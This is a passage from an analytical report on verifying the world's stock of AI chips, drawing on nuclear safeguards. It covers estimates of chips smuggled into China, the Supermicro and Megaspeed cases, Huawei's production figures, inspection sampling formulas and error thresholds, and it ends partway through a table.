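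The resale route multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each sells. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 vendors for that year, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. Typical mid-range values of 75 vendors and 1,600 chips each would give 120,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumes that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through vendors, because some buyers arrange their own imports. Dividing 120,000 by 0.82 gives a total of about 146,000 smuggled chips. A few very large vendors could make this total much higher, which is why the resale route's range for both years has such a high upper end, at 230,000 to 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

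Epoch AI's final estimate is an average of the two routes, with more weight on diversion. Averaging narrowed the range and raised its low end to 290,000, higher than the low end of either route. Narrowing the range this way assumes that the two routes have independent errors, but they share some evidence. Five cases appear in both sets of data. The Financial Times, a main source for the resale market, repeatedly mentioned Supermicro servers, and some of those may be the same servers as in the indictment. The real uncertainty is therefore probably somewhat wider than the published range.

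### Earlier estimates

Two earlier estimates gave lower but similar totals. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, modelled smuggling in 2024, and Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk extended the calculation to 2025. Epoch AI compares their medians with its own:

| Quantity | Earlier estimate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (CNAS) | 169,000 |
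| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) | 280,000 |
| Chips, both years | 378,000 (ChinaTalk) | 466,000 |
| H100-equivalents, both years | 452,000 (ChinaTalk) | 663,000 |

Over the two years, Epoch AI's new estimate has 23 per cent more chips than ChinaTalk's and 47 per cent more H100-equivalents. The second gap is larger because ChinaTalk assumed that most of the chips smuggled in 2025 were H100s, while Epoch AI assumed that about half were the newer and much faster Blackwells. Epoch AI's evidence includes a Financial Times report that the B200, a Blackwell model, was the most widely available chip on the Chinese market.

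The three estimates support each other less than their similarity suggests, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and the resale route also follows the CNAS method. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) contains one separate check. CNAS found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, and the stock that sellers claimed to hold implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable, since sellers can easily advertise chips they don't have.

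Documented shipments are far smaller than any of these totals. The research group C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. At that price, the 50 shipments would have held fewer than 450 chips.

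Ordinary business records can resume once the chips are in China, where selling them is legal. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs* describes invoices from China's tax authority showing that the company Sharetronic had sold about 300 servers containing restricted chips to a subsidiary in Shenzhen for $92 million. With eight chips in each server, they would have held about 2,400 chips. The invoices don't show how Sharetronic got the servers. But an inspector with access to all such invoices could estimate how many restricted chips were in China without guessing a detection rate.

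### Supermicro and Megaspeed

In March 2026 American prosecutors announced the arrest of Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro. According to Fortune (2026), they accused him of running a $2.5 billion scheme to send the company's servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors did not name Supermicro itself in the case.

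The indictment gives its main figures in dollars, and Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips at roughly $31,000 each. Prosecutors explicitly place only $510 million of the servers in China, or about 16,000 chips at the same price. Other passages suggest that most of the servers went there, so Epoch AI assumes that between $1.25 billion and the full $2.5 billion worth did. The number of chips that reached China therefore remains uncertain by a factor of two, even after a detailed criminal investigation. This uncertainty doesn't affect an estimate of Nvidia's output, since Nvidia would have recorded revenue from the chips wherever the servers ended up.

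Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. That count comes from customs data in Malaysia and Indonesia, according to Thairath Online. Nvidia had catalogued servers and racks at Megaspeed's sites equivalent to about 86,000 chips. The comparison is simple:

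| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Reported imports | at least 136,000 |
| Catalogued at Megaspeed's sites | about 86,000 |
| Difference | about 50,000 |

The difference is 37 per cent of the imports. At the average import value of about $33,800 per chip, it is worth $1.7 billion. Epoch AI assumes that four in five of these chips were B200s, which would make them equivalent to about 111,000 H100s.

Like an inventory difference in plutonium accounts, the gap does not prove diversion. Some chips may have been in storage, in transit or at sites that Nvidia did not catalogue. If Nvidia made its count before the last shipments arrived, timing would explain part of the gap. A chip could also appear twice in customs data if it crossed the border between Malaysia and Indonesia. Epoch AI considers it possible that none of the 50,000 reached China. In December 2025 Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia said it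 had found no evidence of diversion.

Later investigations have not publicly settled the matter. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement in November that Commerce had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024. Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed that month. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

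Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips. Malaysia is investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary re-exported hardware it had imported, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, so anyone exporting American technology to them needs a licence. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred. Bot Mutiny found no report of criminal charges against Megaspeed.

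The census could be much more informative than the listing. If the law firm records each chip's serial number, Nvidia can compare them with its sales records and identify which chips are absent. A chip in a warehouse would then count as found, and the timing of shipments would no longer matter. The result would be most convincing if Nvidia or a government chose which chips to check, since Megaspeed is paying for the census.

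### TSMC dies in Huawei processors

Diversion can also happen before a chip is packaged. American rules forced TSMC to stop supplying Huawei in September 2020. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, opened a Huawei Ascend 910B and found that TSMC had made its processor die. TSMC alerted the American government. Reuters then reported that the die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and that TSMC had stopped shipping to Sophgo. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. In June 2025 CNAS noted that TSMC was under investigation over its part in making Huawei's chips.

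The teardown showed where that die came from. Each foundry's process produces transistors and wiring of characteristic shapes and sizes, which a laboratory can compare with those in known chips. But a single die could not show how many others Huawei had. Similarly, North Korea's reprocessing waste could not show how much plutonium the country had separated.

The next step is easier for chips. TSMC billed its customer for the wafers and should be able to count the good dies from its test logs. To produce a total, TSMC would need a reliable list of the orders that ended up with Huawei, but not Huawei's cooperation. Outsiders, who lack those records, disagree on the number. American officials told the researcher Gregory Allen that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies, while Lennart Heim of the research organization RAND estimated nearly 3 million.

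An analyst could also count these dies twice in a world total, once in TSMC's output for Sophgo and again as Huawei processors. Leaving them out of Huawei's output would avoid the double count but make China's stock look too small.

### How many chips Huawei made in 2025

Huawei is not a listed company and does not publish how many AI chips it makes. Its main products in 2024 and 2025 were the Ascend 910B and the newer 910C. For 2024 most analysts put shipments of the 910B at 400,000 to 450,000, although the Financial Times reported only 200,000. Estimates for 2025, which Epoch AI collected, differ by a factor of four:

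| Source | 910B | 910C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | not separated | not separated | 200,000 |
| Bloomberg | not given | about 300,000 | not given |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 |

Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department's figure may cover only chips produced entirely within China, while the other figures include chips with TSMC dies and imported memory.

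The number of dies makes this explanation plausible, so both estimates could be correct. A 910B has one processor die and a 910C has two, so the SemiAnalysis estimate requires 152,000 + 2 × 653,000 ≈ 1.46 million dies. The Commerce Department's 200,000 chips would need between 200,000 and 400,000, depending on the mix. TSMC would have had to supply the other 1.1 to 1.3 million. If TSMC made 2 to 3 million in total and Huawei used about 500,000 in 2024, enough would have been left for 2025, even after some losses in packaging.

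But this does not show that the department meant the narrower count. Its figure was a forecast an official gave Congress in June 2025, and it may simply have been too low. The department also had a reason to present Huawei's production as small, because it administers the export controls that are supposed to limit that production.

Epoch AI trusts SemiAnalysis most because its estimate is far more detailed than the others. Epoch AI estimates about 800,000 chips, equal to 530,000 H100s, with a range of 450,000 to 620,000 H100s. The Commerce Department's figure is well below that range, since even 200,000 of the faster 910Cs would equal only about 150,000 H100s. Epoch AI's range is realistic only if the department was counting something else or was wrong.

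Forecasts can be too high as well. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, used a projection of 1.9 million Huawei chips for 2024 and 2025 combined, while Epoch AI's estimates for those years add up to 1.25 million. The paper also left smuggled chips out of its total for China because they were too hard to quantify, so that total probably overcounted Huawei chips and undercounted imported ones.

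### Targets for 2026 and the memory limit

The figures for 2026 are mostly targets. According to Bloomberg, Huawei planned to double its output of the 910C to about 600,000. Cambricon aimed for 500,000 chips, more than four times its 2025 sales, including up to 300,000 of its more advanced Siyuan 590 and 690. SMIC manufactures Cambricon's chips and also has to make more of Huawei's as the stock of TSMC dies runs down, so the two designers compete for the same factory time.

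Memory may limit Huawei's AI chip output more than factory time does. Epoch AI notes that Huawei depended on imported high-bandwidth memory until the United States tightened its export controls. A 910C uses eight stacks of this memory and a 910B uses four, so the 653,000 910Cs and 152,000 910Bs that SemiAnalysis estimated for 2025 would have required about 5.8 million stacks. Samsung reportedly shipped 7 million stacks to China in December 2024, which would have been enough for all of these chips, with about 1.2 million left over.

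Making 600,000 910Cs in 2026 would take 4.8 million memory stacks. The Siyuan 590 carries 80 gigabytes of memory, or five stacks of 16 gigabytes. If the Siyuan 690 needs no more than that, 300,000 Cambricon chips would take another 1.5 million stacks, for a total of 6.3 million.

China's main prospective supplier is the memory maker CXMT. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT could make about 2 million stacks in 2026. Adding the 1.2 million left from Samsung's shipment gives 3.2 million, about half of what the two companies' targets would require. The targets could still be met, because Chinese companies had also bought memory before that December, and more may have arrived since through diversion. Huawei has also announced memory of its own design, so CXMT's output may not represent all Chinese production.

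The calculation shows that inspectors would most need to know how many memory stacks CXMT makes. If it made 4 million instead of 2 million, Huawei could build another 250,000 910Cs. Foreign sellers have records of the memory China imports, but not of the memory CXMT makes. As domestic memory replaces the imported stockpile, outsiders will lose one of their better ways to put an upper bound on Chinese chip output.

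### How closely a closed supply chain resembles a secret weapons programme

A fully Chinese AI chip would have a Chinese designer, foundry, memory maker and buyer. China's government could order all of them to alter or withhold their records, as Russia's government could with the ministries that recorded its plutonium transfers. CSIS expects China to keep its manufacturing capacity and yields hidden, and thinks the United States may not learn of major advances until one or two years after they happen.

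Yield, the share of dies that work, matters as much as capacity. Suppose inspectors knew that a plant had processed exactly 20,000 wafers, each with room for 80 AI processor dies. The plant would have made 480,000 good dies at a yield of 30 per cent and 960,000 at 60 per cent. Foundries treat yields as commercial secrets even where no government asks them to, so an outsider who sees the factory and its deliveries of blank wafers can misjudge its output by a factor of two.

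China's chip industry nevertheless depends on foreign equipment. SMIC began making advanced 7-nanometre chips in 2022. CSIS explains that it used an older kind of lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns with light, and exposed each layer several times. The Dutch company ASML supplies most of these machines. Its delivery and service records could set an upper limit on how many wafers SMIC can process, as uranium sales records can for plutonium production. The same machines also make phone processors, so the limit on AI chips alone is loose. It will become looser if China replaces the imported machines with its own.

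SMIC and Cambricon also publish accounts for their shareholders, and Cambricon's can be checked against reporting on a buyer's purchases. Cambricon reported that one customer provided 79.1 per cent of its revenue in 2024. According to separate reporting, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, bought about 20,000 of the roughly 25,000 Siyuan 590s shipped that year, or 80 per cent. But Huawei, which makes far more AI chips than Cambricon, has no outside shareholders to report to. China could also allow listed companies to publish less if the figures became important to an arms agreement.

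Commercial sales also provide evidence. Huawei and Cambricon want many customers, so their chips spread to data centres across the country, and some reach laboratories that can take them apart. A weapons programme, by contrast, keeps its plutonium under guard. Outsiders can learn a Chinese AI chip's design, foundry and approximate date from a single example, and perhaps more from the markings on a larger sample.

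For production up to 2025, China's supply chain was only partly closed. Its chips contained many TSMC dies and foreign memory stacks, and the companies that sold them can still count what they supplied. The dies SMIC makes today leave no such record abroad. If the government ordered chips for its own use, built them entirely from Chinese parts and never sold them, inspectors would depend on the state's own logs, as they would in a weapons programme. Access to the factory would help them less than access to a reactor, where they can check the logs against irradiated graphite.

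## Counting millions of items instead of measuring tonnes

Inspectors at a plutonium plant or a data centre start from the operator's list of what is there. At the plant they check the list by weighing and analysing the material, while at the data centre they can check it by reading the serial numbers on the chips.

### Bulk material and items

The IAEA's safeguards glossary divides nuclear material into items and bulk material. Items are individually identifiable units, such as fuel assemblies or numbered drums. Bulk material is either loose, like a liquid, gas or powder, or in many small unnumbered pieces, such as fuel pellets. Most reactors and fuel stores hold only items, while enrichment, fuel-making and reprocessing plants handle bulk material.

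Operators of both kinds of site regularly compare their books with their stock:

**inventory difference = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock**

At a site that holds only items, the material balance should be zero. Any other result points to a problem, such as a bookkeeping mistake, that inspectors should investigate. At a bulk plant the balance is rarely zero, because each term is a measurement with its own error. Some material also stays behind in pipes and filters, where operators can only estimate it.

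The measurement error grows with the amount of material that passes through the plant. The IAEA expects a typical uncertainty of 0.2 per cent at an enrichment plant, 0.5 per cent at a plant that makes plutonium fuel and 1 per cent at one that separates plutonium from spent fuel. At a plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, 1 per cent is 80 kg, enough for 20 or more warheads.

Repeated weighing removes only part of this error. Suppose the plant weighs its 8 tonnes in 1,000 batches of 8 kg. If each weighing is off by a random 1 per cent, or 80 g, most of the errors cancel and the total is off by about 2.5 kg (80 g × √1,000). If the scale instead reads 0.5 per cent too high every time, the errors add up to 40 kg. An operator could therefore remove some plutonium, leave the loss in the declared inventory difference and blame it on measurement error.

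Bulk material can also lose its identity. When an operator pours two batches of plutonium solution into one tank, the accounts replace both with a new batch, and nobody can separate the originals. An operator can also take a little from many containers. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of 500 cylinders of enriched uranium, each containing 60 kg of uranium-235. Someone who wanted 75 kg could take 37.5 kg from each of two cylinders, or 150 grams from each of the 500. The inspectors in the example have three measuring methods, with typical errors of 15, 2 and 0.1 per cent. A loss of 150 grams is only 0.25 per cent of a cylinder's uranium-235, so only the most precise method has a real chance of detecting it, and the inspectors use that method on just seven cylinders.

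Nobody can remove 0.25 per cent of a chip. Each chip is either at its listed location or somewhere else, and its identifier distinguishes it from every other chip of the same model. Chips also remain separate items when an operator puts them in the same room. If one chip is missing from a site with 100,000, a full check would show a shortfall of exactly one and identify the missing chip.

Inspectors still have to confirm that the object in front of them is the chip on the list. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how the defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly prepared for an inspection by setting out dummy servers, with copied labels and serial-number stickers, in place of real servers that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors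 test whether the equipment works, and suggest using the chip's built-in secret key to confirm its identity in doubtful cases.

### How many chips to check

Inspectors could check a large country's list of AI chips without reading the identifier of every chip, which would be an enormous job. They only need to read enough identifiers to have a good chance of finding one false entry, since a single missing chip would justify a closer look. The IAEA plans its checks of nuclear items in the same way.

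Suppose a list contains N chips and D of the entries are false, meaning that the chip is not where the list puts it. Inspectors choose n entries at random and ask to see those chips. If they are willing to accept a probability b of missing every false entry, the number they need to check is

**n = (1 − b^(1/D)) × (N − (D − 1)/2)**

The formula comes from working out how likely the false entries are to escape. The first one escapes the sample with probability (N − n)/N, or 1 − n/N. If it does, the next escapes with probability 1 − n/(N − 1), and so on until the last. These probabilities are nearly equal, so the formula uses the middle one for all of them, in which N has fallen by (D − 1)/2. The probability that all D entries escape is then about

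**b = (1 − n/(N − (D − 1)/2))^D**

and solving this for n gives the formula.

With 1 million listed chips, 10,000 false entries and b = 0.05, the first bracket is 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0002995 and the second is about 995,000. Multiplying them gives 298.03, so inspectors would need to check 299 chips. With 10 million listed chips and the same number of false entries, they would need to check 2,994.

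The IAEA uses a simpler version that multiplies the first bracket by N alone, which gives 300 and 2,996. Krieger and Burr report in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the IAEA's version never exceeds the exact answer by more than three in the cases that matter for safeguards. The agency often accepts a lower chance of success than 95 per cent. At its usual levels of 20, 50 and 90 per cent, the list of 1 million chips would need 23, 69 and 230 checks.

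When false entries make up a small share of the list, a 95 per cent chance of finding one takes about 3 × N/D checks. The effort therefore depends on the ratio of listed chips to false entries rather than on the size of the list:

| Chips on the list | False entries | N/D | Checks for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10,000 | 100 | 299 |
| 10 million | 100,000 | 100 | 299 |
| 10 million | 10,000 | 1,000 | 2,994 |
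| 10 million | 1,000 | 10,000 | about 29,900 |
| 10 million | 100 | 100,000 | about 295,000 |

Small violations are therefore harder to detect. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) makes the same point about audits in general. If auditors check a tenth of all items, their chance of selecting at least one of 50 bad items is over 99 per cent, but their chance of selecting a single bad item is only 10 per cent. An agreement would have to specify how many missing chips would matter before anyone could calculate the auditors' workload.

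The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every false entry they check. If convincing dummies fooled them half the time, inspectors would need about twice as many checks. They would also have to choose the chips themselves, because an operator would leave out the missing ones.

### Visiting the sites

Checking 299 chips could take longer than a few weeks, because a random sample from a national list would take inspectors to many buildings. They would have to visit about 95 data centres if the million chips were spread evenly over 100, and about 260 if the chips were spread evenly over 1,000.

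The IAEA measures this work in person-days of inspection, and counts even a small part of a day as a full person-day. The 299 checks would therefore take at least 95 person-days in the first case and 260 in the second, not counting travel. Inspectors could not avoid this by going to ten convenient sites and checking more chips at each. If an operator had removed 10,000 chips from one of 100 data centres, inspectors who visited ten at random would miss that site nine times out of ten, however carefully they checked those ten.

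Even so, 260 person-days is modest by nuclear standards. The IAEA's rules allow up to 50 person-days of routine inspection a year at a reactor or a sealed store. For a plant that handles plutonium in bulk, the annual limit in person-days is 30 times the square root of its stock or throughput in kilograms, whichever is larger. The limit for the plant that separates 8 tonnes a year is therefore 30 × √8,000 ≈ 2,700 person-days. That is about ten times the effort of sampling chips at 1,000 data centres.

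Baker estimated the workload for a far larger stock of 2.5 billion chips, deliberately many more than existed, and a violation that needed 10,000 to 100,000 of them. Detecting it with 90 per cent probability would take 58,000 to 580,000 checks a year. He estimated that the IAEA examines about 140,000 nuclear items a year, assuming inspectors visit 80 per cent of its 700 facilities and check 250 items at each. It also checks 25,000 seals. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) puts the number of facilities at more than 900, which would raise the estimate of items examined to about 180,000.

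Baker's figures look high mainly because they are based on 2.5 billion chips. For a list of 50 million, his method gives about 1,150 to 11,500 checks a year, well below what he thinks the IAEA already does. He also calculates that if a violation needed 10,000 chips, inspectors would examine 0.023 per cent of all chips each year, whatever the total. Even if each check put 100 chips out of use for a day, data centres would lose only about 0.006 per cent of the working time of the world's AI chips. Baker warns that all these calculations are very rough, but the number of chips would still be manageable if they were off by several times.

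The number of sites is less certain. In 2023 Baker cited estimates of 100 to 1,000 large data centres in the world, not all of which would hold advanced AI chips, while the IAEA carried out about 2,900 field inspections a year. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that developers are getting better at training one AI model across several data centres. If an agreement covered only the largest sites, a company could get around it by combining several groups of 5,000 chips. To prevent this, inspectors would have to visit many smaller sites as well.

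Avellar and Grunewald, writing about American export controls, consider on-site inspections effective but expensive, and would reserve them for high-risk exports. The office that enforces the controls is already short of money and modern technology. One alternative they suggest is that inspectors pick a serial number and tell the chip's owner to send that chip to a nearby American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. An owner whose chips had gone to another country would struggle to get one back in time. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake, but inspecting 299 chips this way may well cost less than visiting 260 data centres.

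### Chips that are not on the list

Inspectors who check a random sample from an owner's list can discover that listed chips are missing, but they will miss any chips the owner never listed, because the sample is drawn only from the list. A company could list 5 million chips, show inspectors any of them on request and keep another million elsewhere.

To find unlisted chips in a data centre, inspectors have to work in the opposite direction, choosing chips in the server room and looking up their identifiers on the list. Baker combines the two kinds of check and adds inspectors at the exits so that staff cannot move chips out of a room before anyone has looked at it.

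The checks in the server room also allow inspectors to estimate how many chips exist, using a method called capture-recapture. Biologists use it to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second group and see how many have marks. If a tenth of the second group do, the marked fish are probably about a tenth of all the fish in the lake. For chips, a place on the list serves as the mark:

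**estimated total = listed chips × inspected chips ÷ inspected chips found on the list**

Suppose a company lists 5 million chips, and 1,960 of the 2,000 that inspectors examine are on the list. The company's estimated total is then 5,000,000 × 2,000 ÷ 1,960 ≈ 5.1 million chips, of which about 102,000 are unlisted. Because the sample contains only 40 unlisted chips, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 70,000 to 140,000. The range would be wider if all 40 came from one room, since inspectors might easily have picked a different room.

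The estimate is right only if unlisted chips are as likely to turn up in the sample as listed ones. If they were a tenth as likely to turn up, finding the same 40 chips would mean there were about a million unlisted chips rather than 102,000. If the company kept all its unlisted chips in a warehouse that inspectors never visited, every chip they examined would be on the list, and the estimate would be exactly 5 million no matter how many chips were in the warehouse. Capture-recapture is therefore useful for measuring poor bookkeeping at known sites, but it cannot rule out a hidden site.

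Sampling chips at repair centres, second-hand dealers and recyclers might help a little, because hidden chips break down like any others and some could turn up there. But an owner hiding chips would probably keep them away from these places.

For this reason, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats the search for hidden data centres and scattered collections of chips as a separate task from accounting for known sites. Whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies could all contribute. The nuclear record suggests that intelligence matters most. Baker found that in Syria, North Korea and Iran, the IAEA learned of undeclared facilities mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies rather than from its own routine inspections.

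Such a search would work better for large sites than for small ones. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, data centres with 100,000 chips would probably be easy to find and those with 10,000 relatively easy. It describes the difficulty of finding sites with 1,000 chips as uncertain, and says the search may become quite difficult below 100. An owner could therefore make 10,000 chips much harder to find by dividing them among 100 small sites, but the chips would then be harder to use together.

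### What counts as one chip

The sampling formula treats all chips alike, but an agreement might limit computing capacity, which varies greatly between chip models. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with containers of different weights. *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous* (Jaech and Donoho, 1989) notes that the IAEA's formula assumes equal weights, which is generally untrue. This matters because someone who wants a certain amount of material can get it from fewer containers by choosing the heaviest.

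Suppose a list contains 500,000 of Google's seventh-generation TPUs, worth 2.3 H100-equivalents each, and 500,000 of Nvidia's H20s, worth 0.15 each. Inspectors want a 95 per cent chance of noticing if 10,000 H100-equivalents are missing. The average chip on the list is worth 1.225 H100-equivalents, so they assume about 8,160 chips would be missing and check 366. But the owner could remove 10,000 H100-equivalents by taking only 4,348 TPUs, which would reduce the inspectors' chance of noticing to about 80 per cent.

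Inspectors can solve this by sampling the two models separately, as the IAEA does when it sorts large and small items into different groups. Applying the formula to each model gives 343 TPUs and 21 H20s to check. The total of 364 is slightly fewer than before, and it restores the 95 per cent chance of detection for either model. An owner who removed some of each would gain almost nothing, because the inspectors would have a chance of catching both.

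Confusing dies with packages, which doubled Huang's Blackwell figure, would also distort a capture-recapture estimate. Suppose a company had 5 million packages with two dies each and listed each package under the identifier of one of its dies. If inspectors read the identifiers of 2,000 dies at random, they would find only about 1,000 on the list and estimate a total of 10 million. That is the correct number of dies, but inspectors who mistook it for the number of packages would wrongly accuse the company of hiding half its packages.

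Even a correct list soon goes out of date. Avellar and Grunewald note that American export records show everything a buyer has ever received rather than what is at a site now. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) suggests that data centres could instead file full hardware inventories, modelled on the itemised lists that nuclear facilities send to the IAEA. She considers this hard to do at present because no international body has the power to demand such lists.

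Repairs alone would create many false entries. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. At that rate, the owner of 5 million chips would replace 22,500 a year, more than twice the 10,000 false entries that inspectors might be looking for. If nobody updated the list for a year, a sample of 1,500 chips would include about seven that had been legitimately replaced. Inspectors would know that those seven were missing, but not whether they had gone to a repair centre or a smuggler.

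Resale causes a different error. If the seller and buyer update their lists on different days, a chip may briefly appear on both or on neither. The IAEA handles this problem with nuclear material by matching the sender's record of each shipment with the receiver's. The same check would be easier for chips because each has its own number. A number on two lists is a double count, and inspectors should look for any chip whose number the seller has removed but no buyer has added.

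Scrapping is the most convenient excuse for a missing chip because it leaves the owner with nothing to show. The IAEA similarly warns that if inspectors do not verify what a nuclear operator writes off as waste, the operator can adjust that entry until the inventory difference looks right. Baker suggests that inspectors could watch owners destroy their old chips, or that owners could be required to store them until they are obsolete. Neither measure would help with chips scrapped before an agreement began, for which inspectors would have to rely on the owner's records and any receipts recyclers had kept.

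## How much an error matters and for how long

The IAEA has long had a threshold for how much missing fissile material matters, called the significant quantity. It is roughly the amount a state would need for a first bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture, and is set at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in HEU. AI chips have no agreed equivalent, so a 1 per cent error in a chip count may be harmless or far too large, depending on the threshold negotiators choose.

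### Errors measured in weapons

*Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction* (Connick, Hirst and colleagues, 2021) cites an IPFM estimate that the world's past production of HEU is uncertain by 120 tonnes either way, about a tenth of the present stock. At 90 per cent enrichment, 120 tonnes of HEU contain 108 tonnes of uranium-235, or 4,320 significant quantities of 25 kg. The paper equates the 120 tonnes to 5,000 weapons, which implies 24 kg of HEU for each. Both 4,320 and 5,000 exceed the total of 3,100 deployed strategic warheads that New START allowed the United States and Russia, 1,550 each.

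In a large programme, even very good measurements leave an error equal to the material for many weapons. If graphite samples fixed Russia's plutonium total to within 2 tonnes, as Wood and colleagues' figures suggest they might, the remaining uncertainty would still be 250 significant quantities. In a small programme, a large percentage error may involve very little material. Estimates of North Korea's early plutonium ranged from the declared 90 grams to 14 kg, a factor of more than 150. The gap was less than two significant quantities, but it mattered because it could have meant the difference between no bombs and one or two.

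### Errors measured in data centres

Plutonium cannot explode below a certain mass, but computing has no such minimum, because a small group of chips can often do the same work as a large one given more time. Any threshold for chips is therefore a matter of judgement, and the obvious reference points for setting one differ enormously.

According to Epoch AI, the largest data centre had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 760,000 in May 2026. It projected 1.1 million for SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee from July, and by November was calling Colossus 2 the world's largest. At the other extreme, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

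A 10 per cent error in a world stock of about 50 million H100-equivalents is 5 million, which comes to very different numbers of these units:

| Unit | H100-equivalents | Units in a 10 per cent error | Error equal to one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest data centre, 2026 | 1.1 million | 4.5 | 2.2 per cent |
| Largest data centre, September 2024 | 100,000 | 50 | 0.2 per cent |
| Draft treaty's limit outside monitored sites | 16 | 312,500 | 0.00003 per cent |

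No reconstruction of past sales could come close to the last figure. Even the first would be hard to reach with estimates based on revenue, since Epoch AI says most of its ranges extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central figure. If that applied to the world total, an estimate of 50 million would have a range of 33 to 75 million.

The limit of 16 makes more sense beside the draft's limits on training. It would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second at its peak. If it averages half of that, then

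**training time in seconds = operations ÷ (number of H100s × 10¹⁵)**

| H100s | Time to reach 10²² | Time to reach 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 116 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |

An owner with 16 chips would need two years to reach the prohibited size, while one with 100 could do it in four months. According to the same draft, sites with fewer than 100 chips are expected to be difficult to search for, so an owner could exceed its limit at the kind of site inspectors would be least likely to find. The smuggled chips in China, some 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, could in theory reach 10²⁴ operations in 25 minutes if they were all in one well-connected cluster, but they are presumably scattered among many buyers.

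A training run of 10²⁴ operations is small by current standards. The draft lists two published models that exceed it, DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. The limit is deliberately low, because nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous and too high a limit could be disastrous. Negotiators who worried only about training runs on the scale of the largest data centres could tolerate an error of about one per cent in the world total. Those who wanted to enforce the draft's limits would need to find individual server racks, and a national total would be of little help.

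An error can also be a larger share of one country's stock than of the world's. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. A million undeclared H100-equivalents would be 2 per cent of a world stock of 50 million, but if they were all in China, they would increase that country's stock by about a fifth.

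### How long each error lasts

If a state separated 8 kg of plutonium-239 in 1960, only about 15 grams of it has decayed since. Errors in the accounts last as long as the material, and may grow relative to the stock. If states blended half of the world's highly enriched uranium down into reactor fuel, an uncertainty of 120 tonnes would go from a tenth of the stock to almost a fifth.

This is why physicists still look for ways to correct figures from the Cold War. Connick and colleagues propose using the plastic gaskets in enrichment plants. Uranium gas emits alpha particles, which break the long molecules in the outermost 20 micrometres or so of the plastic. When a laboratory melts and cools a sample, the damaged plastic releases more heat as it recrystallizes. The researchers irradiated samples with a particle accelerator and measured this heat, then calculated what different plants should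 leave behind:

| What the plant made | Heat released, in joules per gram |
|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh plastic) | 18.9 |
| Reactor fuel, 5 per cent uranium-235 | 20.5 |
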